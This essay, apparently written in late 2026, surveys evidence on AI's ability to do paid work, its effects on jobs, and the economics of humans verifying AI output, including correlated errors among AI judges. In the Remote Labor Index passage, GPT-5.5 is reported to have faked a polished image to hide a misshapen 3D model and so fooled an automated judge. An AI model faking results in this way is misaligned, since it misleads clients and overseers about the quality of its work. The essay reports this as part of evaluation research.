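OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks are based on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker and numbering the connections.

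In the scoring process Epoch AI describes, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a professional, and ranks the two. The AI's score is usually the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

The first scores on OpenAI's test came out in September 2025. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks, with GPT-5 close behind. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI has an interest in good scores on its own test, though a rival's model came first in the 2025 results.

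Counting ties as wins raises the AI's score. If a model and the professionals were equally good and a quarter of comparisons ended in ties, the model would score 62.5%, not 50%. But GPT-5.5 lost only 15% of its comparisons, so the professionals could have matched its number of wins only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

Models have improved since April, but the newest GDPval rankings compare them with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis gives each model a chess-style Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scores 1866, and Opus 5, released in July, scores 1730. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 69% of the time.

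### Whole projects

GPT-5.5 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created the index with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which in total took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and that the median project took a person 11.5 hours.

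The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from the summer of 2026:

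| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's rate equals 38 of the 240 projects. Some of the improvement came from a better setup. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticized the work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the other models' budget, because it costs more to run.

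These budgets matter because the average project was worth only about $600. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every attempt, each success would have cost about $950, and the client would still have needed someone to check which attempts had succeeded. The real cost was lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, but automating a job that AI completes one time in six isn't necessarily cheap.

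The failures are often easy to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5 gave the stone crude, rounded prongs. Another wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed. The Center's automated judge apparently could not reliably inspect files this way, and it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators found.

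### Why the scores differ so much

The same model therefore matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's tasks but only 6% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. An obvious explanation is that the freelance projects are longer and offer more chances to make a mistake. By the logic of the O-ring model, a project with ten parts, each done correctly 83% of the time, is entirely correct only 16% of the time.

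But the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This suggests that METR's time horizons, which work fairly well for software, are a poor guide to remote work in general.

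The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or presentations, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve 3D design, architecture, video or sound, and an agent has to operate graphical software to make them and check how they look. GDPval is therefore probably the better guide to what AI can do for a financial analyst, while the Remote Labor Index probably shows more about what it can do for an animator.

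Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. By the time a task starts, someone has already found the client, settled what the client wants and collected the files.

Epoch AI tried to include more of this surrounding work by testing AI on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the models had to gather context themselves and meet the standards Epoch AI sets for people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on the grading rubric. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks, since a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements usually goes back to its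 author.

Scores also depend on how hard the makers want their test to be. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx* from fields where they expect the most capable AI to earn the most money, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12%. None of these percentages measures the share of jobs that AI can do.

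### What people hand over to AI

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude rather than what it can do. It matches conversations with Claude to the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, and records whether Claude did the task for the person or worked on it with them. The January 2026 edition drew on 2 million conversations from the year before. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) summarizes its finding as AI mostly helping people do their jobs. The edition also measured how much autonomy people gave Claude and how often it succeeded, according to Fortune's *Worried about AI taking your job?* (2026).

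Whether someone delegates a task to the model or works alongside it is a less reliable guide to job losses than it might seem. A lawyer can delegate the formatting of a contract and still do the rest of the job, while a designer who works closely with AI all day might produce so much that the firm doesn't replace a colleague who leaves.

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do. Work in Beta's *AI won't take your job. It'll shrink it* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but does 33%. The 33% figure is based on use of Claude, so it excludes work that people do with other companies' models. The 94% figure is a judgment about what is feasible, and the Remote Labor Index gives reason for caution about such judgments.

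A lack of users does not explain the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a person who runs five agents all day each count as one user.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people outside software development. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than a tenth of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

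Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's tools generated more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median legal employee's tools generated 13 times as much. Like the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, these increases don't measure how much work was done. Most of the people who reported these figures work for OpenAI, and the rest were its paid contractors.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links models' ability to their use more directly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that from April to November, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose only 1.4-fold. Businesses therefore mostly moved their requests to better models.

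Departments tended to switch to the new models faster when the models had improved more at their tasks, but the relationship was weak. Across 19 departments, the correlation between improvement on GDPval and growth in use was only 0.34. Improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments even that could be chance. Habit, company rules and the cost of reorganizing work may matter more than small gains in benchmark scores.

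### Physical work

All these measures concern work on computers, so they provide almost no evidence about electricians, plumbers or cooks. GDPval covers only occupations that are mainly digital, and the Remote Labor Index includes only remote projects.

Anthropic has done some small experiments with physical work. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, but people did the physical tasks. In a later experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic compared a group of people who had access to AI with a group who didn't. This comparison measures how much AI helps people control a robot, but not how much work the robot could do without them.

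Driving is a better example of automation, because a robotaxi has no driver. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run," according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). But this prediction covers only one occupation, and being able to drive doesn't bring a robot closer to being able to rewire a house.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

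The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

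The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

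The 19% is a relative gap between two groups of occupations, so it doesn't mean that young people lost 19% of their jobs. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten of those in the exposed group end up in the other one. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, and the gap is 18%, although nobody is unemployed. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, but it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

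The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This could eventually leave fewer experienced workers too. Pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from years on the job.

The main rival explanation is interest rates. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, responding to an earlier version of the study, argues that the pattern is a predictable result of the sharpest rise in rates in decades. When borrowing is expensive, firms often stop hiring before they start firing, which hurts beginners most.

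Higher interest rates have become a less convincing explanation, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked. The gap also persists when the economists leave out technology firms or account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and it was flat or rising where they use it to support their work. Higher interest rates don't readily explain that difference.

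Other problems are harder to dismiss. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that education is what makes a job exposed to AI. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

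Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of the 19% gap, but the study can't show whether it explains most of it or only a few points.

### Freelancers and layoffs

Freelance markets should respond to AI sooner than payrolls do, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't offer another project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 freelancers who completed almost 2.3 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models.

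Clients also changed what they looked for. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If AI lets a mediocre writer produce decent copy, clients have less reason to pay for a good one. A freelancer can therefore keep getting hired but lose much of the extra pay that years of experience used to bring.

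AI also creates some freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. Larger projects for AI specialists also may not help the copywriters whose work disappeared.

Layoff announcements are the weakest evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Executives may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, so some of these cuts might have happened anyway. But the count also leaves out cuts that AI caused but firms didn't attribute to it, and jobs that firms decided not to fill. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll data suggest, most of its effect would not appear in layoff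 announcements.

### Why ability can outrun its effect on jobs

AI can be very capable and still change employment slowly. Suppose all the tasks in an occupation take equal time. AI could do 94% of them, but workers use it for only a third of all the tasks, and it halves the time those take. Workers then save a sixth of their hours, so about 83 people can do the work of 100.

The number of workers the employer needs then depends on how much customers buy. If lower prices lead them to buy 20% more, the employer still needs all 100 people. If they buy no more than before, it needs 17 fewer. But if one worker in ten leaves each year, the employer can make that reduction in less than two years by not hiring replacements, without dismissing anyone. Total employment would fall gradually, and people looking for their first job would notice first.

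The numbers in this example could change quickly. If people used AI for two-thirds of the tasks instead of one-third, they would save a third of their hours, and customers would have to buy 50% more to keep everyone employed. If AI did those tasks without human help, people would save two-thirds of their hours, and customers would have to buy three times as much. The rapid growth in long, delegated tasks on Codex suggests use is moving in this direction, at least among people who already use agents.

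Reliability is another obstacle. An AI system whose work is judged worse than a professional's 15% of the time may be good enough for first drafts but not for work that goes straight to a client. Unless the weaker 15% can be identified in advance, a person has to check all of the output.

### When AI might outperform every office worker

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

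The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 lowers the experts' chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40%.

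The panel appears to have been too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. The survey also took place before most of the year's major results in mathematics.

However, the definition requires success in every occupation, so the date depends on the one that is hardest to automate. By 2026, AI could beat professionals at many written tasks but failed at most animation projects, and the definition gives both kinds of work equal weight.

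Reaching the milestone would not immediately put everyone out of work either, because a system could reach it while costing five times as much as the people it outperformed. An employer might pay that much for brilliant engineering, but would have little reason to pay it for slightly better reception work.

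## Checking the work as the scarce human input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the need to check machines' work will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. Machines can do more and more tasks for almost nothing, but checking depends on people's time and experience, which don't grow with computing power. The argument is partly a reply to Restrepo, who concluded that people "won't be missed" once machines can do every bottleneck task. Catalini and colleagues think people will still be needed to check the work.

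### Two costs and the gap between them

The argument compares two costs for each task. The *cost to automate* is what a machine needs to do the task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (compute × accumulated knowledge).

The *cost to verify* is what a person needs to establish that the result is good:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often recognize a bad result early. But if experts' pay rises faster than their speed, the best checkers cost the most per check.

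Counting the whole delay as a cost of checking is a strong assumption, since the checker can do other work while waiting. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that the checker remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. But one person can be responsible for hundreds of pending results at once, so the formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking slow tasks.

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs no more than it has budgeted for that purpose. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks machines can affordably do minus the share people can affordably check.

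Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Machines can affordably do 60, people can affordably check 50, and 35 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 35%, and the measurability gap is 10 percentage points. The gap understates the problem, because machines can do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. If machines learn to do all 100 tasks, the verifiable share rises to 50%, but the number of tasks they can do without an affordable human check doubles to 50.

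The two costs divide work into four kinds:

| Kind of work | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Removing the background from a photo |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | Writing a 40-year retirement plan |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Fixing a dripping tap |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Bringing up a child |

Catalini and colleagues argue that chatbots and image generators caught on early because users can judge the results in seconds. They worry most about the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work but people can't easily check it. For example, a bad retirement plan can look sensible for decades, and a firm can sell thousands of them before anyone finds out.

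The claim that checking caps the value of AI is stronger than the equations support. They combine human judgment and measurable work with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, the value at which the limit on output disappears. With equal weights, 100 times as much measurable work raises total output tenfold even if people do no more checking. Catalini and colleagues also assume the shape of the two cost curves rather than measuring them, so their paper explains how checking could become a bottleneck but not how much it would limit output.

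### When checking stops paying

Suppose an AI agent writes background reports on people who want to rent a home. Each report costs $1 to produce, and a person paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check it. A check is worth paying for if

error rate × loss from an error > $60.

This assumes that the checker catches every error and can correct it for free.

| Loss from an unchecked error | Error rate above which checking pays |
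|---|---|
| $50 | Never |
| $100 | 60% |
| $1,000 | 6% |
| $10,000 | 0.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.06% |

If the checker misses a fifth of the errors, the threshold for a $1,000 loss rises from 6% to 7.5%.

The $1 production cost does not affect the threshold. Checking accounts for 98% of the cost of a checked report, so halving the price of the AI would make checked reports less than 1% cheaper, but unchecked reports almost 50% cheaper.

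Better AI can also eliminate the checker's job without being able to check the work itself. If an error costs $1,000 and the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the expected loss from leaving a report unchecked falls from $100 to $30. If a check costs more than $30 but less than $100, the firm should stop checking and accept 30 errors in every 1,000 reports, because finding them would cost more than they do.

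The example so far assumes that the firm pays for all its mistakes. Now suppose an error causes $10,000 of harm, mostly to applicants who lose a home because of a false report, and the firm bears only a tenth of it. With an error rate of 2%, the expected harm is $200 per report, of which the firm bears $20. Skipping the $60 check saves the firm $40 on average and leaves other people with $180 of expected harm. The firm will check only if the error rate is above 6%, although checking benefits society overall at any rate above 0.6%.

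Some reports also sell for too little to be checked at a profit. If landlords pay $40 for a report, the firm loses money on every one it checks, but it makes $19 on each unchecked report after paying for production and its share of the harm. If the law made it pay for all the harm, it would lose money whether or not it checked, and it would stop selling $40 reports. Firms that sell more expensive reports would start checking them.

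Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality because bad output can look good until something goes wrong. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its*, an article for MIT's business school, Catalini compares this harm to technical debt, the later work created by shortcuts in software.

### Why the supply of checkers may shrink

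People usually learn to recognize bad work by doing the work themselves. If AI takes over the routine tasks that firms used to give beginners, fewer people will become good enough to check it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and describe it with a simple equation:

change in experience = practice − d × experience,

where d is the rate at which experience is lost, for example when people retire. In the long run, experience settles at practice divided by d. If entry-level practice halves, experience eventually halves too, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. The change is slow. If 10% of experience is lost each year, it takes about seven years to go halfway, at which point checks cost a third more. A firm that stops training juniors may therefore see no harm for years.

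The evidence for this is suggestive. Catalini and colleagues cite research on robotic surgery, where trainees got less practice during operations and had to find other ways to learn. They also cite the relative fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations, which shows that fewer people are starting out in those occupations but doesn't show that checking has become worse.

Deliberate practice could replace some of the lost experience. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI could let beginners compress years of work experience into months. For example, a trainee accountant could search hundreds of invented company accounts for planted errors. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because machines could also learn a task from any simulation that reproduced it perfectly.

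Their second reason concerns people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the AI company can use the correction to train its next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Lawyers as a group might do better by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but one lawyer who refuses to help gains little if another agrees to do it for pay.

These two forces partly conflict, because a shortage of experienced lawyers matters most if machines fail to learn their judgment, while the codifier's curse operates only if machines do learn it. In the paper's main equations, experts' corrections make tasks cheaper to do but not cheaper to check. However, Catalini and colleagues later recommend collecting records of past failures because those records make checking cheaper. Developers could use a record of 10,000 corrected contracts to train an AI to both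 write and review contracts.

The danger is probably greatest when machines are good enough to replace beginners but not experts. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, recommends apprenticeships in supervised checking. A firm may hesitate to fund them because competitors can hire the people it trains.

### Review queues in software

Programmers have long reviewed each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a program. Software should therefore be one of the first fields where a shortage of reviewers appears.

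*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. The average pull request was 154% larger, and review time was 91% longer. If these averages can be combined, the teams merged about five times as much code, so reviewers spent less time on each line even though reviews took longer. Bug counts rose by 9%, much less than the amount of code, but bugs can take a long time to appear.

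The most detailed evidence comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The survey asked those who had reviewed code before AI what had changed:

| Change since AI-written code | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
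| Harder to keep up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors cannot explain a change more often | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |

The last row gives some evidence that the junior loop is missing. One reviewer complained that they had become "just a pass through" to language models instead of teaching engineers.

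The survey recorded developers' impressions, not measured delays or defects, and only about 9% of the people contacted responded. Some expected problems did not appear. Developers who said code now broke the project's conventions more often did not outnumber those who said it did so less often, and developers reported seeing the same mistakes repeated less often than before.

AI reviewers had not solved the problem of volume. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and far more said it had improved and sped up their reviews than said the opposite. But those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so it doesn't show that AI review makes things worse. It does suggest that any time AI saved did not offset the extra code.

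The work of checking often falls on someone other than the person who used the AI. In open-source projects, anyone can use AI to generate a proposed code change in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out whether it is any good. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers in 31 countries about this problem. The reviewers were willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, well tested and backed by a person who could answer questions and would maintain the code. Most of their objections were not to AI itself.

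Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. This is a modest increase per change, and the strain on reviewers comes mainly from the number and size of the changes.

Many projects have responded by making contributors do more of the checking. Of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 118 had AI policies, and 74% of those required human involvement. Newman and colleagues recommend that contributors have an AI review their code and fix the problems before asking a person to review it. A contributor who has to spend an hour on each change will send fewer careless ones.

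Organizations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", whereas the Debian project requires human review of every change. Each policy could be right for the code it covers. Debian is an operating system that many other systems depend on, so an error there could do much more damage than one in StrongDM's code.

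In scientific publishing, the clearest backlog is in mathematics, where most of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October had no formal proof. Elsewhere, the pressure on reviewers may still be building. If the extra projects that social scientists started with Claude Code become papers, journals will need more reviewers or have to accept less careful reviews.

### What machines can check

Catalini and colleagues' definition of verification makes it partly human, because once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automated test, they count it as execution instead. Any checking that machines learn to do therefore stops counting as verification. The important questions are how much verification is left and how fast that amount shrinks.

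Automated tests and proof checkers have already taken over much of the checking. They work well when someone can state exactly what counts as correct, but a program can pass every test and still not be what the client wanted.

Sampling can greatly reduce the human work that remains. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen background reports and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This costs $18,000 whether the firm produces 10,000 reports or a million. If each error costs $1,000, a rate below 1% is low enough that the firm can stop checking every report. If each error costs $100,000, the firm would need about 5,000 checks without finding an error, at a cost of $300,000, and might have to start again with each new model. Sampling is much better at controlling common, moderate errors than rare, very costly ones.

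Triage is more efficient if AI can identify the risky reports. Suppose 2% of reports contain an error that costs $1,000, a human check costs $60, and an AI system flags a tenth of the reports, which contain 80% of the errors. Checking only the flagged reports costs $6 per report, averaged over all reports, and leaves $4 of expected losses. The total of $10 is half the $20 expected loss from checking nothing and a sixth of the $60 cost of checking everything. Human checking is worth paying for in this example only because AI reduces the number of reports humans check by 90%.

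**AI checkers** could go further and replace the person. Suppose an AI check costs $1 and catches half the errors. If six AI checkers each caught half of what the previous ones had missed, they would reduce an error rate of 2% to about 0.03%. A $60 human check would then not be worthwhile even if an error cost $100,000. But if all six missed the same errors, the rate would fall only to 1%, and a perfect human check would be worth $1,000.

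### Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to share the blind spots of the systems they check, and recent measurements support them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

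k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies. The best single judge did about as well as the full panel or better.

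A judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" were probably reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only two votes on another test, which had fixed answers. People also share some mistakes. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was worth four to six independent votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may not go away as models improve. An AI judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Decision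 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

These results show that a second AI opinion is worth less than it seems, but it still has value. If an error costs $1,000, a $1 AI check that cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $10 on average. It also leaves fewer errors for a human to find, which makes a human check harder to justify. Catalini and colleagues go further and assume that AI checking makes systems drift much faster from what people want. That could happen if firms treated agreement among nine models as near-certain proof and stopped checking further, but none of these studies measured it.

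The studies also tested AI judges on short questions. An AI reviewer that can run a program, search for sources or redo a calculation has evidence that the original system may have lacked, so its errors could be more independent of that system's, even if the same company trained both.

AI checkers still need to be checked against something. Kohli needed answers from people to find out that nine AI judges were worth two votes. Kohli also cites a proof that an AI judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of reliable answers needed. But a few thousand human answers can be enough to test a system that does millions of tasks, so this need could support a small profession without requiring people to check most work.

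Insurance can cover losses from the errors that remain. If the firm is liable for a $1,000 loss that happens 2% of the time, insurance might cost a little over $20 per report, much less than a $60 check. For a $10,000 loss at the same error rate, it would cost over $200, and an insurer would probably insist on checks. Insurance can therefore reduce human checking or increase it, and it works only if the insurer can estimate the error rate. It also doesn't compensate an applicant who has lost a home unless someone is liable.

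### When checking would remain human work

Human checking is likely to be temporary in work where errors show up quickly and are easy to undo. When a company makes small changes to an internal website, for example, automated tests can catch many of the faults, users will notice others, and the company can restore the old version within minutes. As AI becomes more accurate, it also becomes harder to justify paying a person to check the changes.

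Human checkers could remain necessary for much longer where errors are rare, severe and slow to appear, as in dam design. Engineers can't sample thousands of failed dams, and several AI reviewers might overlook the same flaw. Even there, people stay technically necessary only while they catch errors that machines miss. If AI reviewers became better than engineers and less likely to share each other's mistakes, a human check would add little safety. The shortage of experienced people that Catalini and colleagues predict would make this happen sooner, since poorly trained checkers are easier to outperform.

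Machines can't fully take over checks that depend on what a particular person wants. An AI system might predict very accurately whether a couple will like the design for their new kitchen, but if it predicts they will and they don't, the prediction was wrong. Their approval may always be necessary, although giving it takes a few minutes and nobody pays them for it.

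## Whether human overseers improve the result

An overseer improves a machine's work only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. Chess has the longest record of how such partnerships perform, because people have played alongside machines for almost as long as machines have been able to beat them.

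### Chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls beating Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The match with programs ended 3–3, because the programs removed Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

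From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mix of humans and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed the win more to their skill in steering the computers than to their own playing ability. Although each amateur was a far weaker player than the engines, the team was stronger than an engine alone.

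Human–engine chess teams kept their advantage over engines alone for some years. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014) that these teams won 53 games in a freestyle tournament that year, while engines alone won 42. The teams may also have had better hardware or prepared openings, so the margin doesn't show how much the people contributed.

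Humans had largely stopped improving on chess engines' play by the early 2020s, though no single event marks the change. The best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. If human judgment still added much, the best players would regularly beat opponents who simply copied their engine's moves.

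In principle, a weaker chess player might still help a stronger one by sometimes suggesting a better move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired a strong engine with a program trained to imitate human moves, and studied how to choose between their suggestions. A perfect chooser would have gained a lot from having both. A chess expert could identify only a small part of those gains, and a neural network trained to choose did better than the expert.

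### What experiments have found

The same pattern appears outside chess. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

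When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the result worse. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at telling when to trust the AI.

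Combining people with AI worsened results on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, but worked better on creative tasks, such as writing text. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work, so the finding for those tasks is much less certain. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference. All these experiments predate current models, and most tested AI that only gave a prediction.

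Later medical trials used language models that doctors could question, with better results:

- **Treatment decisions.** Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 6.5 percentage points higher, but no better than GPT-4 alone.
- **Diagnosis.** In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested 70 doctors. Accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 90%.

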